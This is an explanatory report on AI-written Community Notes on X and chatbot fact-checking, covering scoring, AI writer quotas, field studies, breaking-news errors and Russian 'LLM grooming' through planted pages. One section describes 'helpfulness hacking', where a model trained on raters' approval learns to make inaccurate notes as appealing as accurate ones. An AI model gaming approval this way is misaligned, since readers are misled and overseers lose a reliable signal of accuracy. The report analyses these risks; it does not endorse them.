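The system can explain every rating of note A by placing the note on one side. It predicts 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 for a rater at −1 and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 for a rater at +1. Both sides liked note B equally, so viewpoint can't explain its ratings, and almost all of its approval above the general mean counts as helpfulness.

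The unequal penalties matter most when only one side rates a note. If ten raters at −1 all call a note helpful and nobody at +1 rates it, the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The system assigns one-sixth of the extra approval to helpfulness and five-sixths to viewpoint, which gives the note a score of about 0.12. With equal penalties, the score would be 0.35.

The real system estimates raters' viewpoints and the notes' scores at the same time. It then drops unreliable raters and scores everything again. In the 2022 version, raters were kept only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the system's provisional labels. This and similar filters removed about half of the raters. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude people who honestly and persistently disagree with the consensus.

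Twitter's survey suggests that the method finds notes with wider appeal. Its choices seemed about three percentage points more helpful to Democrats and about ten points more helpful to Republicans than notes chosen by simpler rules, such as requiring 84% "helpful" votes.

### How AI writers earn access

X announced in July 2025 that it would let automated accounts write Community Notes. The accounts would have to "earn the ability to write notes" and could lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules in detail. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

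Outside developers connect their programs to an interface that supplies posts, accepts notes and reports how people have rated them. Posts arrive in four feeds. The two smallest, with about 430 and 2,300 posts a day, contain posts for which several users have requested a note. The third, with about 6,500, requires only one request. The largest, with about 24,000, also includes posts with only an indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. A post usually starts in the largest feed and moves to smaller ones as requests accumulate. The smaller feeds therefore have a higher share of posts that deserve a note, but deliver them later. The median post is ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and three hours old when it reaches the largest.

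A new AI note writer first has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent practice notes:

1. At least 95% must contain working links.
2. A program that detects harassment and abuse must clear at least 98%.
3. The notes must score well enough on ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings, which predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

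None of these tests checks whether a note is true. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had begun the process, 32 of them had published a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

Successful writers then get a daily quota based on their hit rate:

hit rate = (displayed notes − notes labelled "not helpful") ÷ all notes.

A writer with 18 displayed notes, three labelled "not helpful" and 79 undecided has a hit rate of 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. The limit is 50 at a hit rate of 10% and reaches its maximum of 500 at 20%. If raters find eight of a writer's last ten decided notes unhelpful, the limit falls to two notes a day. Human writers have no such quota. Among human notes that received enough ratings to count, X displayed 10.4% and labelled 9.0% "not helpful". That is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer about five notes a day.

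### Inside the Community Writer

SpaceXAI itself runs the most productive AI note writer, which it calls the Community Writer. To choose posts, the program uses a model that predicts whether each one will end up with a displayed note, based on the post's text, its author's history and measures of attention such as views and replies. In the widest feed, the model discards 83% of posts but keeps about three-quarters of those that later got a displayed note from a human writer. The program works on the newest posts first, so a backlog doesn't delay notes on fresh ones.

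Two language models then research each chosen post by searching the web and X, opening links and examining images. One is Grok 4.20, and the other, CN Grok, is a version with extra training on Community Notes data. Either can skip a post if it isn't misleading or the evidence is too weak. Otherwise each drafts up to three notes, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each model.

Other models screen the draft notes. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating a mistake. A third checks screenshots of the post and of the note's sources. For example, if the note claims that a video comes from an earlier event, the source has to show exactly the same footage.

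After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute. A statistical model uses the ratings so far, grouped by raters' viewpoints, to estimate the note's chance of being displayed, and the program deletes the note if display is unlikely. It can do this after only three ratings if the estimated chance is low enough. This saves other raters from reading a note that would probably never be displayed, though a few hostile early raters might also get a good one deleted.

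Miller and colleagues counted how many posts remained after each stage between 2 and 29 June 2026. A post can appear in more than one row if it moved between feeds.

| Feed | Posts | Passed first model | Draft written | Note submitted | Note displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
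| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

Writing corrections is now the easy part of the process. In the widest feed, the program got one note displayed for every 722 posts. Most of those posts probably needed no correction, but the program also discarded 88% of the posts for which it had already written a draft.

### Results from June 2026

In those four weeks the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, and its notes received 22% of ratings. It therefore had nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note that survived, it was first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people.

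The X team that built the program also made these measurements. The team has released the code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of the work. The evaluation covers display, speed and use of ratings, but not the accuracy of the notes.

Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as posts where people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some of those people might have written one if the AI had not. The team also reports that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. For every 100 notes displayed at the start of that year, there were therefore 186 at the end. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, everyone else wrote about 89, a fall of about a tenth. AI has therefore added many notes, but it also seems to have replaced some human ones or made up for writers who were leaving anyway. Indicator,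 the news site that Mantzarlis helps run, found that the number of people writing at least one note a month had already fallen by 8.4% in 2025.

### Li and Bakker's field test

Two MIT researchers, Li and Bakker (2026), tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes the program, which used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was justified and to write it. Newer models have since replaced both. The program wrote no note for 29% of the posts it received because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because it had too little evidence. The test doesn't rely on X's measurements, but it was run by supporters of the idea, since both researchers had helped write the 2025 paper with X's staff.

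One study compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters preferred the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, those in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. Raters also praised the AI notes' sources more often and complained of bias or speculation less often.

The advantage varied much more across the political spectrum than the summary result suggests. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, they estimated the advantage at nearly ten points out of 100 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning raters. A system that requires agreement between the two sides would benefit more from a smaller advantage on both.

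X nonetheless displayed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing could explain the difference. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write whenever they liked. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes had a median of 22. The scoring formula uses the same penalty to pull every note's helpfulness score toward zero, so a note with few ratings has less evidence to offset it.

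To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more of the AI notes passed the threshold, but that difference could have been due to chance. Raters who judged both an AI note and a human one on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the other cases. These results support a modest advantage for AI writing, much smaller than X's shares of displayed notes might suggest. The Community Writer probably succeeds in large part because it chooses posts well and withdraws weak notes.

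*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, found that X had displayed 18.0% of all AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, but only 8.9% of human ones. However, AI writers work from posts that other users have already questioned, while people write about any post. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes did as well as the AI notes in R Street's count, so much of the gap R Street found may come from the choice of posts.

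Li and Bakker found no clear advantage for AI notes on posts about AI-generated content. Their program did best on health and conspiracy theories, where it could find authoritative sources. It had no reverse image search and could not read SynthID watermarks. AI writers label 39.4% of the posts they write about as manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for people, and R Street suggests from this that AI writers are naturally good at detecting altered images. But a label shows only what the writer believed, and the field test gives little reason to think AI writers judge such posts better than people do.

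### Rater attention as the limit

AI can write notes but cannot rate them, so each extra note adds to the work of the same volunteers. X needs about ten ratings before it displays a note, and 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. R Street Institute counted 7,040 AI notes waiting mainly because too few people had looked at them.

R Street's figures also allow a rough estimate of raters' capacity. Raters gave about 33.6 million ratings in just under seven months, or 165,000 a day. Each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, including those given to AI notes that never appeared. At that rate, raters could approve about 540 AI notes a day if they ignored human notes. The widest feed supplies 24,000 posts. Each displayed human note took 908 ratings by the same measure, so AI notes use volunteers' time more efficiently, but the number of ratings still limits how many notes can appear.

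How raters spread their ratings across notes matters as much as how many they give. Popular notes get hundreds of ratings, far more than the system needs to reach a decision. A daily total of 165,000 ratings would be enough to judge 16,500 notes if each note got ten. X could get closer to this by sending raters to notes with few ratings, but people rate what they come across and what interests them.

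The Community Writer's designers deal with the shortage mainly by using the quotas, the rejecting models and early deletion to send raters fewer weak notes. This approach has a drawback missing from the original case for AI notes. Li and colleagues promised corrections for obscure claims. But the model that chooses posts drops many that few people will see, because too few raters would see them either, so the volunteers' attention still determines which claims AI can usefully answer.

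AI notes also waste some of the raters' attention by taking posts too literally. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who criticized a note called it unnecessary in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones. R Street cites an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, although the post was a joke. It counted 277,282 complaints that an AI note was not needed, which would take volunteers about 6,900 hours at a minute and a half each.

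Asking people to help with the writing doesn't solve the problem. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes written by early May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. The comparison is partly unfair, since collaborative notes mostly covered posts that had no other kind of note.

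Volunteers may also lose interest. Indicator reported in autumn 2025 that 63% of people who started writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. That decline began before X admitted AI writers. Mantzarlis and two colleagues found that people whose first note just passed the display threshold were 5% more likely to write another than people whose first note just missed it. If AI notes take up more of the raters' time, fewer people will get that encouragement. Miller and colleagues reply that raters also like to see the notes they rate displayed, and that this happens more often with AI notes.

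Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts so that one set of ratings covers more posts. That would bring back the matching problems that Meta faces with fact-checks. R Street goes further and proposes AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than human ones. These raters could clear the backlog quickly, but because they would help approve notes that AI had written, they would also weaken the main argument for trusting the system.

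### Agreement between opposing sides is not accuracy

The scoring method uses no information about whether a note is correct except the ratings, so a false note can pass if both sides believe it, and a true one can fail if one side resents it.

AI writers make mistakes that raters need to catch. In October 2025, an AI writer that X calls Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated new MSNBC footage of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, so X never displayed it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which has since disappeared. Raters also blocked a note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Human review kept both notes from being displayed, as intended, but the Boston case shows that a draft can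 do harm before review is finished. By mid-November, Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes, more than any other writer since September, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025).

Organised groups can interfere with accurate notes. CJR reported that Shadow of Ezra, a popular account, posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim appeared within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note was no longer shown. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another, although the sequence of events doesn't prove that the campaign caused the note's removal.

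In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the scoring method on simulated raters and notes, having decided in advance which notes were helpful. The method suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes and was sensitive to biased raters. Simulation results depend on how realistically researchers model people's behaviour, so they can't give the error rate on X. But in the original paper, Wojcik and colleagues openly preferred leaving out good notes to displaying bad ones, because bad ones would damage the programme's reputation.

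*The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) points out that that choice has the greatest drawbacks on divisive subjects, where agreement is hardest to reach. AI may help a little by writing in a more neutral tone. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, though some of that gap again probably comes from the choice of posts.

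To defend the system's accuracy, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. The study is good evidence that agreement and accuracy can go together, but it predates AI writers and covers a subject with unusually good sources, so it is weak evidence about the notes that X displays now.

### Models that learn to please raters

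Training on ratings could weaken the connection between approval and accuracy. Li and colleagues raise this risk themselves and call it "helpfulness hacking". A model rewarded for raters' approval may learn to sound neutral and cite impressive sources even when its conclusion is wrong. It may also become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

The accuracy of displayed notes depends on whether raters notice errors. Suppose 90% of submitted notes are accurate, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes but only 5% of the inaccurate ones. Then 97.3% of displayed notes are accurate (18 ÷ 18.5). If the AI learns to make its inaccurate notes as appealing as its accurate ones, raters approve 20% of both, and the figure falls to 90%, the same as for all submitted notes. The number of displayed notes would rise from 18.5 to 20 per 100 submitted, so a team that measured success only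 by that number would see an improvement.

The Community Writer uses past ratings at nearly every stage, from choosing posts and training CN Grok to picking drafts and deleting notes. The check on screenshots is a useful exception because it compares the note with its sources, but it applies only to posts with pictures or video. It is meant to catch mistakes like the one about the Boston protest.

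Li and colleagues propose using two AIs to help raters examine a note more closely. One would attack the note by checking its sources and searching for counter-evidence, the other would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. They also want to reward models for trying new approaches, since a model that only maximises its predicted score would probably settle on one bland, inoffensive style. Both proposals are plausible, but published studies of AI notes have tested neither. A more direct safeguard would be for independent fact-checkers to examine a random sample of displayed AI notes every month, and for developers to train their models on the errors found.

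### One company owns the platform and the main writer

Community Notes was meant to spread authority among many people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to Indicator. It argues that a project to give ordinary users more power has given it to a few hobbyists and researchers. By June, more than half of the displayed notes came from a program run by SpaceXAI, which also owns the platform and the models that the program uses.

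Elon Musk, the company's owner, has strong political views and a changeable attitude to the programme. By early 2025 he had praised its scoring method for two years, according to CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025), but he has also accused the programme of being "gamed by governments & legacy media", as Indicator noted. A consistent bias in Grok could affect thousands of notes. Raters can reject a slanted note, but the clearest sign of bias might be the posts Grok didn't correct, where raters may have no note to judge.

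Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer has no special access. It runs outside SpaceXAI's internal systems, uses only the public interface and is subject to the same tests and quotas as any other AI writer. Anyone can copy its code or build a rival, and human writers can cover whatever it misses. When Indicator asked about AI's growing role, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the rising number of displayed AI notes shows that people value them.

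X is unusually open about how it scores notes. De and colleagues, for example, ran the core of the official scoring code on the programme's entire history in less than a day. If X secretly favoured its own notes at the scoring stage, outsiders would have a good chance of noticing.

Outsiders know less about how the AI writes notes. The released code includes the instructions that SpaceXAI gives its models, but these don't show everything CN Grok learned in training. Competition is also less equal than the shared quotas suggest. X forbids developers to use its interface or content to train or fine-tune foundation models, the large general models that AI writers depend on. SpaceXAI, however, gave CN Grok extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues plan a forum for comparing AI writers directly, but until X lets rivals train on the same terms, the results will partly reflect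 the advantage of owning the data.

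## The view that automated checking can make public information worse

Raters kept the note that misdated the Boston protest from appearing on X, but nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Some fact-checkers and misinformation researchers therefore think automated checking can leave people worse informed than no checking. They worry that chatbots answer questions about breaking news before there is enough evidence, and that propagandists can publish false pages for chatbots to find. They also point out that chatbots draw on the work of fact-checkers and volunteers, who may do less of it if people ask a chatbot instead.

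### Errors during breaking news

Chatbots have particular trouble checking claims in the first hours of an event. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, quotes Cameron Martel, a Johns Hopkins researcher, who thinks LLMs can be very helpful against old myths that people have often debunked, but said they have no existing body of information about current events. Web search only partly solves this problem, because within an hour of an attack there may be accurate reports that it happened, but nothing about a particular video that supposedly shows it.

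The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online disinformation, studied how Grok handled fact-checking during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. Its researchers collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June and used an LLM to pick out those about the conflict. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that nearly 130,000 posts were about the conflict, and that almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

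An AI-generated video that supposedly showed Ben Gurion airport in Tel Aviv in ruins had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it tagged the chatbot Grok and challenged people to check the video with it. Grok contradicted him, but other users kept asking, tagging it 353 times and getting 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory replies within the same minute. Some replies cited a real missile attack on Ben Gurion from early May. Others described text in the video that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

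An inconsistent chatbot is useful to anyone who wants support for a false claim. If each reply had a 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked ten times would have a 98% chance of getting at least one confirmation (1 − 0.69¹⁰) and could post a screenshot of only that reply. Real replies also depend on how people word the question, so a determined user might need fewer attempts.

Accurate news can make this kind of error more likely. When users asked Grok about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, several of its replies said the video appeared real and relied on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were credible evidence that Iran had struck the city, which made the video plausible, but they contained no evidence about where the video came from. A human checker would have looked for the earliest copy or tried to identify the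 buildings.

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, documented the same mistake a month earlier, during the fighting between India and Pakistan. Users asked Grok about a video that supposedly showed Karachi's port after an Indian attack but actually showed Philadelphia after a plane crash. Grok's reply mentioned a "DUNKIN" sign as a possible reason for caution, but still concluded that the video likely showed the aftermath of Indian strikes in Pakistan. The hedging means this was not quite a "confident error", but it did not help readers much, because Grok reached the wrong conclusion despite the strongest clue in the picture.

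From February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims that its journalists were checking, then asked again after it had published its articles. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all of which now have successors. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors over five months, 33 before its articles appeared and six afterwards.

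More than half of the listed errors concerned pictures or video. In one from the 2026 Iran war, Grok and ChatGPT both identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called it an old video. ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted a fake photograph of a moon crater with the Earth behind it, and Grok accepted an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. The footage had a false caption, so a user who trusted Gemini would have correctly rejected the post but also believed that the fire never happened.

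Full Fact did not publish the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The list also counts each claim once, even if several models got it wrong. For example, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a 2025 march for one in May 2026, which counts as one error. Full Fact reached the models through their programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps most people use, and Google and OpenAI both objected to the test. Testing through these interfaces doesn't necessarily make chatbots look worse, though. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that versions of Grok reached this way agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did.

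Chatbots do better on subjects with stable, official sources. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading models the same 22 questions about topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The models typically erred by giving outdated facts as current or presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. This narrows the critics' case, since a chatbot that fails on a video from a war zone may still be a good guide to voting rules.

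Some errors about breaking news are also avoidable with today's methods. In June 2025, a post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies about it, and all of them stated that Grok could not verify the claim. This claim may have been easier to handle than the airport video because there was no footage that might have seemed to confirm it.

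Defenders of chatbots can also argue that wartime videos are a small part of what people ask about. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the requests Grok answered, 89.8% were about whether a claim was true and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. But the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", so they would have missed many people who asked "is this real?" or "is this AI?". Their sample also ends on 28 February, the day the Iran war began.

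The best reply to the critics is that most of these users would otherwise get no answer. Seven months after the requests, 84.4% of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample had no Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one that was displayed. Professional checks are even rarer. Indicator strongly advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict, but it also cites research suggesting that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong overall and may improve over time.

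Critics would answer that without a reply, a doubtful person at least stays in doubt. About one in three replies about the airport video confirmed that an airport had been damaged. Whether the replies helped people on balance depends on how much worse it is to be wrongly reassured than to stay unsure. The difference may be small for someone deciding whether to share the video, but it could be large for someone deciding whether to drive to that airport.

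### False pages that machines can find

A false page can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The faster way is through retrieval, when the chatbot searches for pages before it answers. Publishers of false stories can write pages that closely match the wording of questions people are likely to ask, and copy them across many sites so that one source looks like several. A page can affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, and until the search engine or the chatbot's developer excludes it.

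The slower way is through training. A model becomes more likely to reproduce a statement that appears many times in its training text. The effect appears only when a newly trained model comes out, but it is harder to undo because there is no page to remove. People call attempts to influence chatbots this way "LLM grooming", though some writers also use the term for planted search results.

Both methods work best in a data void, a subject on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. Twenty false articles about an event are unlikely to rank near the top of the results if a thousand reliable ones cover it, but they may be the only results if nobody else has written about it. In *Talking points*, an investigation of Russian state media in chatbot answers, Maristany de las Casas (2025) says hostile states may be trying to exploit data voids.

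A story about Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, shows how a planted page can end up in a chatbot's answer. Someone made an imitation of the Romanian news site Digi24. It carried an article claiming that Grosu had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", along with an AI-generated recording of his voice. When NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about the claim, those from Mistral, Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity repeated it as fact, according to Euronews (2025). Several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of pro-Russian sites. Lawfare points out that such stories can get into answers without any attack on the chatbot itself. An ordinary search will find a story once enough fringe sites have repeated it.

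The Pravda network seems to have been built to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported this conclusion from NewsGuard, which inferred the aim from the network's behaviour. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper about a language model for European languages, reports that the network's more than 190 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

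A network may be able to influence a model's answers about a minor politician by supplying most of the text about that person, even if its articles are a tiny part of the training data. At 500 words each, 3.6 million articles would contain 1.8 billion words, while the largest models train on trillions. Developers can respond by leaving the network's sites out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's Russian-language data. But a list of domains can't catch a story that has moved to a site not yet listed, such as the imitation of Digi24.

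Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat planted stories. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. That August, it tested a wider set of false claims and found a rate of 35%, up from 18% a year earlier. The results ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, according to Mezha. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time.

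The rise in 2025 partly reflects a change in how chatbots respond. They used to refuse many questions about the news, and a refusal can't repeat a falsehood. Developers then reduced refusals and added live web search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that these changes also made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts. NewsGuard chooses current falsehoods for each audit, so the fall to 28% may mean either that the chatbots improved or that the claims were easier.

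Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an article about the results, the researchers add that most of these references were there to debunk the content. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered, which suggests the chatbots used dubious pages because they found little else.

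The low figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Running 13 prompts once on four chatbots in two cities gives 104 answers, of which about five would contain disinformation. If the researchers had replaced one harmless prompt with one that fooled every chatbot in both cities, the rate would have risen to about 13%. NewsGuard's figures also depend on its choices, because it picks claims it already knows are false and circulating. Neither result is an estimate of how often an ordinary user meets propaganda in an answer. That requires the user to ask about a subject that reliable outlets have neglected, in terms that match the planted pages.

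Riddle, a site about Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure subjects before they attract attention. An informal test at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) fits this explanation. It used two of NewsGuard's prompts, one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump and the other about Volodymyr Zelensky banning Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false, relying on and linking to fact-checks that people had written by then.

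None of this is good evidence that Russia has changed what models learn in training. When an answer links to a Pravda site, the chatbot found the page by searching. When an answer repeats a false claim without a link, the claim could have come from training or from a search, and auditors who see only the finished answer can't tell which. Planted search results are better documented than planted training data, and easier to fix.

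### The human checks behind machine answers

If data voids are the main weakness, chatbots depend on the people who fill them. Factnameh filled them for Persian-language claims during the 2026 Iran war. ASL19 found that Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April. Nearly two-thirds of the mentions came in the first two days. Many concerned the school in Minab, which Factnameh's journalists had identified as the site of the disputed videos. Factnameh works in Persian and could hardly have reached so many of Grok's users by itself.

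The number is small compared with Grok's output of about 450,000 posts in four days of the previous war. But Grok may also have used Factnameh's work without naming it. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. If answers based on Factnameh named it at the same rate, 560 mentions would imply about 1,840 answers. The true number could easily be lower, since a chatbot may be more likely to name a source when it has found a fact-check of the exact claim.

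Several results suggest that chatbots do better once a person has checked the claim. ASL19 cites earlier research that found this for Grok. In DFRLab's study, Grok began citing the Community Note on the airport video within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance. It then used the note 67 times to reject the video, although some replies still called the footage real. Alt News reports that in July 2025 Grok named the wrong Indian state as the location of a video of a car hitting a scooter. Grok corrected the location after a journalist replied with a police statement.

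Full Fact's comparison suggests the same thing, since the chatbots made most of their errors before it published its articles. But the articles did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted as real a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok had also invented a remark about Britain by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact covered it, Grok made a new mistake and denied that Mamdani was mayor.

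These comparisons can't separate the effect of a fact-check from the effect of time. By the time Full Fact publishes, other journalists may have covered the story. A chatbot's answer can also change from one attempt to the next. A better test would be to ask the same chatbot the same questions on the same day, with fact-checking sites blocked from its search results in half of the attempts.

The volunteers who write Community Notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, describe the notes as frequently reliant on them, and name Wikipedia and news media as other common sources. Counting links to fact-checking sites would understate this reliance, because a volunteer may read a fact-check and then link to the official document it cites. The dependence can also be indirect. For example,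 a fact-checker traces a video and publishes an article, a volunteer writes a note based on the article, and Grok rejects the video because of the note. The person who asked Grok may never learn of the fact-checker's work.

A decline in human checking could do serious damage without much change in a chatbot's average accuracy. Suppose people have checked a share *c* of the claims that users ask about, and the chatbot is right about those with probability *a* and about the others with probability *b*. Its overall accuracy is

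*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

If *a* is 90%, *b* is 65% and *c* falls from 40% to 20%, overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 70%, but accuracy on the claims that people no longer check falls from 90% to 65%. Those claims are likely to be in smaller languages or about subjects that few outlets cover, where propagandists would also face the least competition.

Fact-checkers might benefit from this dependence if chatbots took their work to more people. ASL19 urges them to add ClaimReview tags and to make sure their sites allow the programs AI companies use to collect pages. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 14.6% of organisations blocked these programs and 22.6% did not know whether they did. Blocking the programs is one of the few ways fact-checkers can make an AI company pay for access, but it also keeps good evidence out of chatbots' answers and may leave a false page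 as the only source on a claim.

### What automation has to do with lost income

Only 2.9% of organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey (about four) had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. Of the respondents, 67.2% described themselves as financially vulnerable and 8.8% as in crisis, meaning they faced an emergency such as trouble meeting payroll or a possible closure within six months.

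Most of the recent financial damage to fact-checkers had causes other than AI. Meta's and TikTok's programmes each supplied a smaller share of revenue in 2025 than in 2024, but Meta replaced the American part of its programme with volunteers' notes, not a chatbot. The survey report also attributes the financial pressure to the end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which had supported media in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. It does not list AI as a cause.

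| Source of pressure | Evidence in 2025 | Link to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's programme | Average share of revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3% | None shown; the company chose Community Notes |
| TikTok's programme | Average share fell from 11.9% to 5.1% | None shown |
| Closure of USAID | Less media funding in four regions | None |
| AI companies' use of fact-checks | 2.9% of organisations had agreements | Direct, but no measured loss |

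The published average revenue shares for all 11 sources in 2025 add up to 128%, so each average probably leaves out organisations that reported nothing for that source. If so, Meta's programme supplied less than 34.3% of revenue across the whole group, and part of the change since 2024 may come from differences in which organisations reported revenue from it. Still, 37.7% of the 85 organisations that answered a separate question about Meta's share said they depended on it for more than half of their revenue.

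The survey shows no general loss of audience for fact-checkers so far, though AI could hurt them by giving people answers without a visit to their sites. Of the organisations surveyed, 62% said their audience had grown in 2025 and only 13.9% reported a fall. Much of that growth may have come from short videos on social media, so it is weak evidence about website visits. Fewer visits would do less immediate harm to most fact-checkers than to a newspaper, because they get most of their money from grants and Meta. Over time, though, an outlet may find it hard to show donors how many people it reaches if chatbots use its work without naming it.

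Automation has therefore caused little of the measured loss of income, but it may make the loss harder to reverse. A platform that already offers instant answers has less reason to pay for slow ones, and AI companies have so far paid very few of the people whose work improves the instant answers.

### Fewer notes after Grok arrived

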